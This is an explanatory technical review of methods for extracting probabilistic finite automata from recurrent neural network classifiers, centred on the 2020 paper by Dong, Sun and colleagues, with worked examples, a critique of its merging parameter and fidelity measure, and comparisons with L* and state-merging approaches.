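# Interpreting recurrent neural networks through probabilistic automata: the work of Jun Sun and colleagues

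## Why researchers turn recurrent networks into automata

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal vector of numbers after each item. Engineers have used RNNs to recognise speech, translate between languages and sort texts by sentiment. People can't easily tell what a trained RNN has learned by looking at its numbers, so since the early 1990s computer scientists have tried to approximate RNNs with finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states. If the number of states is small, a person can draw the automaton on a page. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards interpreting recurrent neural networks through probabilistic abstraction*, use an automaton whose transitions carry probabilities. They presented the method at the International Conference on Automated Software Engineering that September.

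### One film review, word by word

Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with a Rotten Tomatoes review that calls a film "a fine little amuse-bouche to keep your appetite whetted". A cleaning step removes the most common words and leaves nine: film, rival, live, fine, little, amuse-bouche, keep, appetite, whetted. A separate tool, word2vec, turns each word into a list of 300 numbers. The network then labels the review positive or negative.

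Between one word and the next the network carries a vector called the hidden state, which in these experiments has 512 numbers. At each word it computes a new one:

$$s_t = f(Ux_t + Ws_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current word, and $s_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous word. $U$ and $W$ are tables of numbers learned in training, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function such as tanh. So the hidden state after "film" depends on one word, and the hidden state after "fine" depends on four. After "whetted", the network multiplies the ninth and last hidden state by another learned table, $V$, converts the result into a probability for each label, and chooses the more probable one. The label depends only on that last hidden state, so "fine" can affect it only by changing those 512 numbers.

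The paper uses two common network designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Both replace the formula above with more elaborate arithmetic, including "gates" that control how much old information stays in the hidden state, but they still update the hidden state one word at a time. Nine words produce nine hidden states of 512 numbers each, or 4,608 numbers in total, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own.

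Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) note in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that an RNN classifier can be regarded as a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. Extraction is the search for a finite machine that approximates it.

### Automata and Markov chains

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. An invented DFA with two states, Warm and Cold, can classify the review above. It starts in Cold. A word of praise moves it to Warm from either state, a complaint moves it to Cold, and any other word leaves the state unchanged. Warm is the accepting state, so a review that ends there counts as positive. "Film", "rival" and "live"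 leave the machine in Cold, "fine" moves it to Warm, and no later word moves it back.

The real network behaves roughly like this on the review. When Dong and colleagues sorted its hidden states into two groups of nearby vectors, the states after each of the first three words fell into one group, and the states after "fine" and every later word fell into the other.

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) attaches a probability to each transition, and the probabilities of everything that can happen next in a given state add up to 1. In the invented example, a review in the Cold state might continue with a word of praise 20% of the time, continue with some other word 50% of the time, and end there, as a negative review, 30% of the time. Erasing the words from the arrows and keeping only the probabilities leaves a Markov chain, which is a set of states with transition probabilities that depend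 only on the current state:

| Current state | Next state Warm | Next state Cold | Review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 (positive) |
| Cold | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 (negative) |

Let $w$ and $c$ be the probabilities that a review now in Warm or Cold, respectively, ends up positive. Then $w = 0.6w + 0.1c + 0.3$ and $c = 0.2w + 0.5c$, which gives $w = 5/6$ and $c = 1/3$. The DFA could only have labeled Warm "positive" and Cold "negative", without these probabilities.

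The formal definition in the 2020 paper makes the probabilities sum to 1 over the symbols for each pair of states. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's algorithm divides by everything that can follow a state. The definition in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) gives the correct sum.

### What a small machine is good for

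The first reason to extract an automaton is that people can follow it. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, take interpretability to mean that a person can consistently predict a model's result or work through every step of it in reasonable time. A person can do this with a small automaton by following its arrows, but not with an RNN, whose steps are nonlinear arithmetic on long vectors. Hou and Zhou extracted two-state automata from networks trained on film reviews and looked at which words caused a move from one state to the other. In some automata this move led to acceptance, and the words were mostly positive, such as "wonderful" and "spectacular". In others it led to rejection, and the words were mostly negative, such as "dullest" and "confusing". The sorting was imperfect ("wicked" and "corruption" were among the words leading to acceptance),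 but nobody could have learned even that much by reading the network's weights.

The other reason is that software engineers already have tools for finite-state models. Model checking works out whether a system can reach a given state or, in its probabilistic form, how likely it is to do so, as in the small calculation above. Model-based testing uses the model to generate test cases, and runtime monitoring compares a running system's behaviour with the model. Dong and colleagues argue that verifying neural networks directly tends to take a lot of computation or to work only for narrow classes of network, so a simpler stand-in is attractive. However, a tool's conclusions are about the stand-in and apply to the network only as far as the two agree.

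Researchers still build automata for the same reasons, although RNNs are no longer the standard language models. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes finite-state machines built from the recorded actions of agents that run on large language models. One use of these machines is a runtime monitor that stops failing runs early.

### Earlier routes and where they stopped

Giles, Miller and colleagues described the basic method in the early 1990s, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to recognise strings of 0s and 1s that obeyed a hidden grammar, and then looked for the grammar inside the network. They divided each neuron's output range, from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal parts, which splits the space of hidden states of a network with $N$ neurons into $q^N$ cells. They called this clustering, although the cells come from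 a fixed grid and not from the data. Each cell that the network visited became a state of a DFA. To find the transitions, they fed the network each symbol, 0 or 1, from each of these cells and noted which cell it moved to. They then merged redundant states with a standard algorithm.

Researchers had good reason to expect that they could extract automata from recurrent networks. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, plotted the hidden states of a four-neuron network trained to reject any string with three consecutive 0s, and found that the points formed clusters. A DFA for that language needs only four states: three to track whether the string so far ends in none, one or two 0s, and one for strings that have already failed. Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language, meaning one that some DFA can recognise,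 must organise its hidden states to match that DFA (recounted in Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*). The theorem does not apply to film reviews, where nobody has a DFA that defines the right answer.

The grid was the method's weak point. Different values of $q$ gave different automata, so Omlin and Giles needed a rule of thumb to choose among them. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The networks of the 1990s had ten neurons or fewer, but with 512 neurons even $q = 2$ gives $2^{512}$ cells, or about $10^{154}$. A network's states fall in only a tiny fraction of these cells, but when Weiss and colleagues tried the grid on networks with far fewer than 512 neurons, they often got automata that had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete.

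Their own method replaces the fixed grid with queries to the network. It uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns a DFA from a teacher that can answer two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the RNN's classification of the string answers. The second is whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if not, where it goes wrong. There is no direct way to get this answer from the RNN, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed DFA with a coarse map of the network's hidden states. When the two disagree on a string, they run the string through the network. If the DFA was wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample; otherwise the map was too coarse, and they refine it.

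Extracting a DFA with L\* works very well for networks that have cleanly learned a simple language. It can also reveal when a network has not done so. One network had perfect training and test scores on recognising email addresses, but extraction showed that it accepted "25.net". However, no compact DFA describes such a network, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that L\* does not tolerate noise, so extraction from networks with complicated behaviour becomes very slow and produces large automata.

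Vocabulary is a separate obstacle. L\* has to ask what follows each state for every symbol in the alphabet. The email language has 38 symbols, while Dong and colleagues put the vocabulary of their Rotten Tomatoes reviews at 20,995 words, so each new state would cost at least that many questions. On film reviews the method ran out of time. (They give 388,441 words for their other set of reviews, from IMDB, but that figure probably describes a larger collection than the one they trained on, since 3,730 reviews of at most 50 words cannot hold more than 186,500.)

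In 2019 Weiss and the same two colleagues extended L\* to probabilities. Their method treats two situations as the same state if the network's predictions for the next symbol differ by no more than a set tolerance, and it produces a PFA in which each symbol still leads to exactly one next state. They knew of no earlier work that learned such automata from RNNs. The idea of using probabilities therefore predates the 2020 paper, but they applied it to networks that predict the next symbol, whereas the 2020 paper deals with networks that label a whole text. They also report that simple tables of word-sequence frequencies did better than their automata on natural language.

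Hou and Zhou took the other approach, which uses no queries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes active learning, where the learner gets feedback from the network, from passive learning, which needs only a set of recorded runs. Hou and Zhou recorded the hidden states, grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre, and made each group a state. This method can handle a large vocabulary because it only has to count transitions that occurred. However, the same word can lead from one group to several different groups, since the hidden states in a group are similar but not identical. To make the automaton deterministic, Hou and Zhou kept only the most frequent transition for each word from each group. If a word led from A to B 60 times and from A to C 40 times, the automaton would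 record that it always leads to B. They acknowledge that this loses information and makes the automaton less accurate than the network.

### What Dong, Sun and their co-authors proposed

Jun Sun came to this problem from software verification. He is a professor of computer science at Singapore Management University, according to the university's *Faculty Profile*, and a co-founder of the PAT model checker, according to FM 2026's conference biography, *Jun Sun*. In *Research Statement*, Sun (2024) describes his interest as applying formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways of analysing systems, to safety and security, lately with an emphasis on AI. Sun is the third of eight authors on the 2020 paper. Guoliang Dong of Zhejiang University is the first author, and Jingyi Wang and Xinyu Wang of the same university are the corresponding authors.

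The first of the paper's two main ideas is to keep the probabilities. Dong and colleagues hold that DFAs are too simple to imitate a network trained on real data, and that adding states until one fits would make it impossible to read and require a lot of computation to extract. Probabilities are meant to make up for the lost expressiveness without the extra states. In the 60–40 case above, a PFA can keep both branches. Dong and colleagues also argue from psychology that human reasoning is often probabilistic, and that people understand complex systems by taking shortcuts and ignoring unlikely cases. This analogy seems weaker than the technical argument, because ignoring unlikely cases is close to what Hou and Zhou did, and the advantage of a PFA is that it can keep them.

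Like Hou and Zhou, Sun and colleagues group the hidden states with k-means, but the groups become the automaton's alphabet, and a learning algorithm then works out the states and their probabilities. Because the symbols are groups of hidden states rather than words, the size of the vocabulary no longer matters. The drawback is that the network has to process a review before the automaton can.

Their other idea is to let the user choose the automaton's minimum fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it gives the same label as the network. They argue that aiming for the closest possible match often produces an automaton with so many states and transitions that it is hard to extract and interpret. If every hidden state formed its own group, the automaton would match the network perfectly but be about as hard to read as the network. The procedure starts with two groups of hidden states and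 adds one group at a time until the automaton meets the target or time runs out. A user who asks for 90% fidelity should generally get a smaller automaton than one who asks for 99%.

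## How the probabilistic automaton is learned

The method turns each training text into a short string of symbols and then learns an automaton from the strings. In an earlier paper, *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016), Wang, Sun and colleagues learned Markov chains from recorded runs of various systems and then applied model checking to the chains. They found that, given the same amount of time, sampling more runs could be a better way to estimate a probability than learning a model, though a learned model helps when nobody can write one by hand. In the 2020 paper, the recorded runs come from a neural network.

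### From hidden states to strings

Dong and colleagues run every training text through the network and save the hidden state after each word. The Rotten Tomatoes training set has 8,528 reviews, which gives roughly 90,000 vectors (an estimate worked out from the automaton they print, not a figure in the paper). K-means then sorts the vectors into $K$ clusters so as to make this sum as small as it can:

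$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h\in C_k}\lVert h-\bar h_k\rVert^2$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of hidden states in cluster $k$, and $\bar h_k$ is their mean. The printed formula also multiplies each cluster's sum by the cluster's size, which standard k-means does not do. K-means uses only the positions of the vectors, not the words, their order or the labels.

Clustering hidden states assumes that nearby states behave alike, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hou and Zhou plotted 400 hidden states from each of four network designs in two dimensions, and saw about ten clumps in each of three plots. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) examined networks trained on regular languages, whose correct automata are known. In most cases, simple boundaries could separate hidden states belonging to different automaton states, but clusters could straddle those boundaries,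 and the results depended heavily on the clustering method and its settings.

After clustering, Dong and colleagues turn each text into an abstract trace by replacing every hidden state with its cluster number, putting a start symbol $s$ in front and adding the text's label at the end. With two clusters, the nine-word film review becomes s, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, P, where P means "positive". The start symbol, the $K$ clusters and the two labels make an alphabet of $K+3$ symbols. *Analyzing Recurrent Neural Network by Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the method, which paired each cluster with the label the network would have given if the text had stopped there. The 2020 version keeps only the final label.

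### The prefix tree

The learning algorithm is AAlergia, which Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*. It first arranges the traces in a tree with one node for each distinct prefix. The 2020 paper illustrates this with 100 traces over two symbols, omitting the start symbol and the labels: 50 are aa, 20 are ab, 10 are aba, 10 are b, 6 are bba and 4 are bbb.

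Each node stores $F$, the number of traces that begin with that node's prefix. Eighty traces begin with a, so $F(a)=80$. Of these, 50 continue with another a and 30 with b, so $F(aa)=50$ and $F(ab)=30$. The probability of moving from a node to its child is the child's count divided by the parent's, which gives $50/80 = 0.625$ from a to aa and $30/80 = 0.375$ from a to ab. At ab, 10 of the 30 traces continue to aba and the other 20 stop. The algorithm represents stopping as a transition from the node to itself.

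This tree is already a probabilistic automaton, and it reproduces the training traces exactly. But it is too large to read when the traces come from thousands of reviews, and it assigns zero probability to any trace that did not occur in training. AAlergia therefore merges nodes that seem to have the same probabilities for the rest of the trace.

Suppose it merges bb into ab. Ten traces pass through bb, and 6 go on to a and 4 to b. The merged node has a count of $30+10=40$. Of these, $10+6=16$ go on to a, 4 go on to b and 20 stop, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The arrow from b to bb now leads to the merged node.

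The paper also adds the ten traces to the nodes above ab, raising a from 80 to 90 and the root from 100 to 110. This looks like a mistake, because the ten traces began with b, and counting them under a as well would change the probability of going from a to ab from 30/80 to 40/90. In the original algorithm, as Mao and colleagues describe it, a merge does not change the counts of earlier nodes.

### When two nodes count as the same

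AAlergia keeps a list of "red" nodes, which will become states of the automaton, and a list of "blue" nodes, which it has yet to examine. At first, the only blue node is the root. The algorithm takes a blue node and compares it with the red nodes one by one. If it finds a compatible red node, it merges the two. If not, the blue node turns red. Either way, the node's children join the blue list, and the algorithm repeats these steps until that list is empty.

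Compatible nodes must end in the same symbol, and what follows them must be similar enough. Let $P(n,\pi)$ be the probability that a trace at node $n$ continues along the path $\pi$, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps. Nodes $n$ and $n'$ pass the test if, for every path $\pi$,

$$|P(n,\pi)-P(n',\pi)| < \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon\log F(n)}{F(n)}}+\sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon\log F(n')}{F(n')}}$$

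The right-hand side shrinks as the counts grow. Two nodes can look different by chance when there are few traces, so the test is lenient then and becomes stricter with more traces. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the test more lenient at every count, which leads to fewer states. Dong and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 64.

That is a very lenient setting. The following values of a single square-root term were calculated from the paper's formula, assuming the logarithm is natural; the paper does not give them.

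| Traces through the node | Term with $\epsilon=64$ | Term with $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 9.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 4.21 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.20 |
| 3,085 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 8,528 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so if either node has a count between 2 and 3,085, its term alone guarantees that the test will pass. Even two nodes with 8,528 traces each, the size of the paper's largest training set, have a combined bound of 1.28. So when both nodes have at least two traces, the comparison of futures never prevents a merge, which depends only on whether the nodes share a last symbol. This assumes that the counts come from the original tree, as they do in Mao and colleagues' version. With $\epsilon=1$, a single term exceeds 1 only for counts from 2 to 16.

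Dong and colleagues say they took the value 64 from the empirical results of Mao and colleagues, who call the parameter $\alpha$, but those results don't single out 64. Mao and colleagues proved that any $\alpha$ above 1 is enough for the algorithm to recover the right structure eventually, if the data come from a Markov chain in which each symbol leads from a state to at most one next state. For limited data, they tuned $\alpha$ with a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra states. In most of their experiments, a wide range of values gave the same best model, and 64 was usually the top of that range, though in a few the range ended at 4 or 8. They concluded that some constant above 1 would generally be enough. Wang and colleagues later found that the score can rise and fall repeatedly as the parameter changes, so a search for the best value may miss it. A fixed value avoids that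 problem, though 64 is far larger than the proof requires.

If the last symbol decides every merge, each cluster ends up with exactly one state. The result is a Markov chain that records how often each cluster follows each other cluster. Counting pairs of neighbouring symbols would produce the same chain without a tree or a merging algorithm. This is an inference from the formula. It matters because Dong and colleagues present AAlergia's ability to capture dependencies over time as an advantage over earlier work that extracted Markov chains.

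Merging nodes in a prefix tree remains a common technique, and its versions differ mainly in how they test whether two nodes should be merged. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes routines for it in AALpy, a software library for learning automata. *PrefixGuard* (2026) applies the technique to records of agents that run on large language models, and merges prefixes that carry a similar risk of failure. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* compares the hidden states recorded at two nodes instead of what follows them. *FlexFringe* (2022) describes a tool that can judge a whole merge with a single statistical test. This test is meant to overcome a possible weakness of Alergia, the algorithm AAlergia modifies, that can block merges and leave the automaton larger.

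### From the automaton to a prediction

Dong and colleagues show an automaton they extracted, using two clusters, from a GRU network trained on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. It has five states: the start state, one for each cluster and one for each label.

| From | To cluster 0 | To cluster 1 | Ends positive | Ends negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0525 | 0.9475 | – | – |
| Cluster 0 | 0.8413 | 0.0399 | 0.1155 | 0.0033 |
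| Cluster 1 | 0.0710 | 0.8466 | 0.0123 | 0.0702 |

Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding.

To classify a text, Dong and colleagues run it through the network and assign its hidden states to clusters. They then follow the resulting trace, which omits the label, through the automaton and compute the probability of reaching each label from the state where the trace stops. The film review's trace stops in cluster 0.

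Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of eventually reaching "positive" from cluster 0 and cluster 1. The table gives

$$p_0 = 0.8413\,p_0 + 0.0399\,p_1 + 0.1155$$
$$p_1 = 0.0710\,p_0 + 0.8466\,p_1 + 0.0123$$

The solution is $p_0 \approx 0.846$ and $p_1 \approx 0.472$. The paper reports probabilities of 0.8463 for positive and 0.1537 for negative, so the automaton correctly labels the review positive.

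Dong and colleagues suggest tracking this probability word by word to get a sense of how the network reaches its decision. In this example it would be 0.47 for the first three words, rise to 0.85 at "fine" and stay there. With only five states, those are the only two values it can take once a review has begun. A review counts as positive if it ends in cluster 0 and negative if it ends in cluster 1, regardless of which states it passed through before.

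The printed numbers also help with two points that the paper's description leaves unclear, though both inferences rest on arithmetic that is not in the paper. One is whether the label at the end of a training trace is the correct label or the network's prediction. In the table, about 90% of the training reviews end either in cluster 0 with a positive label or in cluster 1 with a negative one. The network classifies only 80.96% of the training reviews correctly. Two crude groups of its hidden states are unlikely to beat it by nine points, so the labels are probably the network's predictions.

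The inflated counts in the merging example probably come from a mistake in the paper's description rather than in the program. If the program had added merged traces to the root, the start row should reflect how all the visits divide between the clusters, which is about one third to two thirds. The row's values are instead 0.0525 and 0.9475.

### How many clusters, and how many states

Each time the program adds a cluster to reach the user's fidelity target, it repeats the whole procedure, including k-means. If it reaches the time limit first, it returns the latest automaton. In one set of experiments, Dong and colleagues set a fidelity target of 99% and a time limit of 400 seconds.

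The design assumes that more clusters give a larger and more faithful automaton, which is only roughly true. On the IMDB reviews, adding clusters sometimes lowered the fidelity, so the latest automaton need not be the best one so far. The number of states doesn't rise steadily either. Dong and colleagues report these sizes for automata extracted from GRU networks. The artificial datasets are strings of letters with balanced parentheses and the Tomita grammars, which are seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. The last row, added here, shows how many states there would be if each symbol had exactly one.

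| Dataset | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=6$ | $K=8$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 5 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Balanced parentheses | 5 | 10 | 26 | 15 | 13 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 5 | 11 | 18 | 12 | 48 |
| IMDB | 5 | 46 | 46 | 567 | 1,505 |
| One state per symbol | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The first $K$ that meets the target does not always produce the smallest automaton. On the parentheses task, if six clusters meet the user's target, the automaton has 26 states, although ten clusters would have given 13.

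The $K=2$ column shows five states for every dataset, as expected from the lenient test. The 1,505 states for IMDB are much harder to explain. Dong and colleagues attribute such growth partly to clusters that may behave differently depending on what came before them, and so need several states. For IMDB in particular, they also suspect that the network is so complicated that the algorithm failed to settle on a concise model. But with $\epsilon=64$ the test cannot detect any difference in context, however large, between two nodes that each have at least two traces.

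Nodes with a single trace may be responsible. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so such a node's term in the bound is zero. If both nodes being compared have one trace, the whole bound is zero, and they can merge only if their futures are identical. With ten clusters and reviews of up to 50 words, few reviews will share a long beginning, so the tree should contain many of these nodes.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that AAlergia can produce oversized automata in this way. They simulated a ring of seven processes, each holding a 0 or a 1, which allows 128 combinations. From 1,280 observations, the algorithm learned a model with 809 states for any $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 64. At 64, with so little data, only single-trace nodes could have failed the test. With 10,000 observations, the model had 182 states. If the same thing happened on IMDB, the 1,505 states reflect how many reviews took a unique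 path more than how complicated the network is.

This explanation also has a problem, because if it were right, there should be extra states at $K=2$ too. About 8,080 of the 8,528 Rotten Tomatoes reviews begin in cluster 1. The bound for comparing the node for those reviews with a single-trace node is about 0.65. A single-trace node has only one possible future, with probability 1, and that future is usually rare among the 8,080 reviews. The difference should therefore exceed the bound, and the two nodes should fail the test. But the published automaton has only one state for cluster 1.

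The outcome may depend on details of the program. Mao and colleagues always take the counts from the original tree and examine nodes in alphabetical order, whereas the 2020 paper describes counts that change with every merge and gives no order. The merging routine in its code, which the paper lists as rnn2automata, would show which version was run. Without that routine, the 1,505 states remain unexplained.

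## How closely the automaton agrees with the network

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 20 networks. They trained one LSTM and one GRU on each of ten binary classification tasks: the seven Tomita grammars, balanced parentheses, the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the IMDB reviews. They extracted an automaton from each network and compared the results with those of two earlier methods, one by Hou and Zhou and the other, L\*, by Weiss and colleagues.

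Their main measure is fidelity, calculated over $n$ test inputs:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A(t_i)=R(t_i)]$$

Here $A(t_i)$ is the automaton's label for the test input $t_i$, $R(t_i)$ is the network's label, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy uses the correct label in place of $R(t_i)$, so an automaton that perfectly imitates a bad network has 100% fidelity but poor accuracy. With two labels, if the network's accuracy is $a$ and the automaton's fidelity is $f$, the automaton's accuracy lies between $|a+f-1|$ and $1-|a-f|$ (this follows from the definitions and is not in the paper). For example, an automaton with 94% fidelity to a network that is 65% accurate is between 59% and 71% accurate.

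### The results

Average fidelity was 94% on the Tomita grammars, 85% on balanced parentheses, 89% on Rotten Tomatoes and 96% on IMDB. Hou and Zhou's method scored between 55% and 64%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The comparison with Weiss and colleagues' method depended on the task. The probabilistic automata were about 3.4 percentage points behind on the artificial languages, where L\* works. On the film reviews, L\* timed out, while the probabilistic automata had a fidelity of 0.86 to 0.95. (The paper's other comparison gives 96% for IMDB, which is outside this range.) L\* also did poorly on ordinary text in the 2019 preprint of the method. Dong and colleagues gave it an hour and only 100 IMDB reviews of at most 20 words, and the resulting automaton was right only slightly more than half the time.

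The results for Tomita 5 and Tomita 6 need a caveat because the networks had not learned these languages. Tomita 5 contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and Tomita 6 contains those in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3. The networks were only about 75% accurate on Tomita 5 and 65% on Tomita 6. In the preprint's test sets, 28% of the strings for Tomita 5 and 32% of those for Tomita 6 belonged to the language, so a network that rejected every string would have been 72% and 68% accurate. If the 2020 test sets had a similar balance, these networks had learned very little, and fidelity to them cannot be used to judge whether the method can recover a language.

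### What the automaton gets to see

The comparison with the older methods is uneven because their automata read only the text, while the probabilistic automaton reads clusters of the network's hidden states. The network has already done most of the computation needed to classify the text when it produces those states.

The last hidden state is especially informative because it determines the network's label. With two labels, the network chooses according to which side of a flat boundary in the space of hidden states the last one is on. If all the last hidden states in a cluster are on the same side, the cluster determines the label. Training a classifier pushes the last hidden states for the two labels to opposite sides of the boundary, so k-means could plausibly separate them fairly well.

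When each cluster has one state, the automaton's prediction depends only on the last cluster. Let $q_k$ be the share of texts that end in cluster $k$, and $p_k$ the share of those that the network labels positive. Then the automaton's fidelity can be at most

$$\sum_k q_k\max(p_k,\,1-p_k)$$

A lookup table that assigns each cluster its more common label reaches this maximum on the texts used to build it, without using any transitions. The obvious control is therefore to predict the label from the last cluster alone, but the paper does not include it.

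The figures below estimate what this control would have shown, using the transition probabilities of the two-cluster automaton that Dong and colleagues print for Rotten Tomatoes. They assume that the labels in the training traces came from the network, as those probabilities suggest.

| Last cluster | Share of reviews ending there | Share of these labelled positive by the network | Automaton's probability of positive |
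|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 97% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 0.47 |

The lookup table would make the same predictions as the automaton, so both would agree with the network on about 90% of the training reviews. The reported fidelity for Rotten Tomatoes is 89%, but that figure comes from test reviews and covers more than this one network, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the last cluster could account for nearly all of the agreement.

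The transitions even make the probabilities worse. Of the reviews that end in cluster 1, the network labels 15% positive, but the automaton gives them a 47% chance of being positive. This is because it calculates the chance of *eventually* reaching the positive label, as if a finished review could continue and move to cluster 0. The automaton still agrees with the network on most of these reviews because 0.47 is below one half. If the figure had been slightly above one half, the automaton would have labelled every review positive and its fidelity would have dropped to about 49%.

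Dong and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that they want to interpret the network, not replace it, so it doesn't matter that someone has to run the network first. This seems a reasonable defence of the design, since an account of how the hidden states move from cluster to cluster could be informative even if it saved no computation. But it makes fidelity a less useful measure. An interpretation of the network rests on the automaton's transitions, and in the example above one could change them considerably without changing any prediction, as long as each of the two probabilities stayed on its side of one half. A better test would be how well the automaton predicts the next cluster in reviews that weren't used to build it, compared with a simple count of which cluster follows which.

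The larger automata, with several states per cluster, can in principle use the earlier part of the trace. The network's label depends only on the last hidden state, so the earlier part can improve fidelity only by helping to locate that state within its cluster. The same control would show how much this helps.

### The 2019 version

In the 2019 preprint, each symbol of a trace included both a cluster and the network's running label. Nodes merge only if they share a last symbol, so each state of the finished automaton had one of these labels.

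The preprint's prediction procedure appears to use the words of the text, not these traces. It keeps track of several possible states, because a word can occur on several transitions, and chooses the most probable path. If the automaton had used the traces, the last symbol would have supplied the answer and the fidelity figures would be meaningless. The Tomita 4 results support this reading, because an automaton that copied the last symbol would have agreed with the network on every string. The GRU classified every training and test string correctly, but its automaton was only 94.6% accurate, so the two must have disagreed on 5.4% of the strings.

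In the preprint, Dong and colleagues describe fidelity as often near-perfect on balanced parentheses, IMDB reviews and a set of spam and ordinary emails. But to save computation, they extracted the automata for the reviews and emails from the test set, which they also used to measure fidelity. The IMDB test set had 400 reviews, averaging about 111 words after cleaning. With 14 clusters, the automaton had 10,812 states, or about 27 per review, so it could have memorised a good part of the data.

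The 2020 version drops the running labels, which removes one way for the network's answers to get into the automaton, but it lets the automaton read hidden states when it makes a prediction. The two sets of fidelity figures therefore measure different things, so the high figures from 2019 do not support those from 2020. Fidelity on balanced parentheses fell from near-perfect to 85%, but the networks and the numbers of clusters also changed, so it is hard to tell whether dropping the running labels caused the fall.

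### Automata that read the input

Several later methods use the network's internal vectors only to build the automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from a prefix tree, as AAlergia does, but build it from input strings instead of cluster sequences. They merge two nodes if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if the two hidden states point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). The resulting DFA classifies new strings without running the network.

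They tested the method on simple RNNs that had learned all seven Tomita grammars perfectly. From 300 short strings per language, it recovered a DFA that matched the network on every test string for Tomita 1 to 6, and on 99.6% for Tomita 7. Each correct DFA has at most four states. Since the networks made no mistakes, fidelity and accuracy are the same here.

Merrill and Tsilivis also tried a k-means method much like Hou and Zhou's. It found the correct DFA for Tomita 1 to 6 but failed on Tomita 7, scoring 57%. This casts some doubt on the baseline in the 2020 paper, where Hou and Zhou's method did not score above 64% on any group of tasks. Differences in the networks or the implementation may account for much of the gap on the Tomita grammars.

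How long the network has trained also matters. Merrill and Tsilivis extracted automata for Tomita 6 from the same network after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. The network was 100% accurate both times, but the later version needed far fewer strings to yield a correct DFA. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) offers an explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe trained an RNN to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and extracted an automaton after every pass. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string. Around the time the training error reached zero, hidden states that required the same future outputs began to merge, until the automaton was finite. The network had trained on strings of up to 10 symbols but now worked on strings of up to 10,000. In such a network, each state of the automaton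 corresponds to a group of hidden states that the network has merged. There is no reason to expect the same of a network trained on film reviews, where there may be no finite rule to learn.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* extends Merrill and Tsilivis's approach to inputs that are real numbers, with transitions that cover ranges of values. These automata also read the input. They had 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita grammars and on seven versions of them with real numbers in place of 0s and 1s, and the networks had again learned the languages almost perfectly. The paper cites the 2020 method but does not test it. (Researchers have also gone in the other direction: Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, use learned automata to initialise state-space models, which are also recurrent, and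 report that training then converges two to five times faster.)

### Natural language without the hidden states

For ordinary text, the closest comparison is *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* by Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022). (This is Meng Sun of Peking University, not Jun Sun.) Their automaton reads words, and they get its states by applying k-means to the label probabilities the network gives after each word, rather than to the network's hidden states. Each word has its own table of probabilities for moving between states.

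Most entries in these tables have no data behind them. One of their datasets, a collection of news titles with seven topics, has 20,317 different words, and by their estimate about half of them occur no more than twice. With 40 states, a word that occurs twice leaves at least 38 rows of its table empty. Much of the paper is about how to fill these rows, and fidelity, which Wei and colleagues call the consistency rate, turns out to depend heavily on the answer:

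| How the automaton handles missing transitions | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fills them with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Makes all next states equally likely | 60% | 86% |
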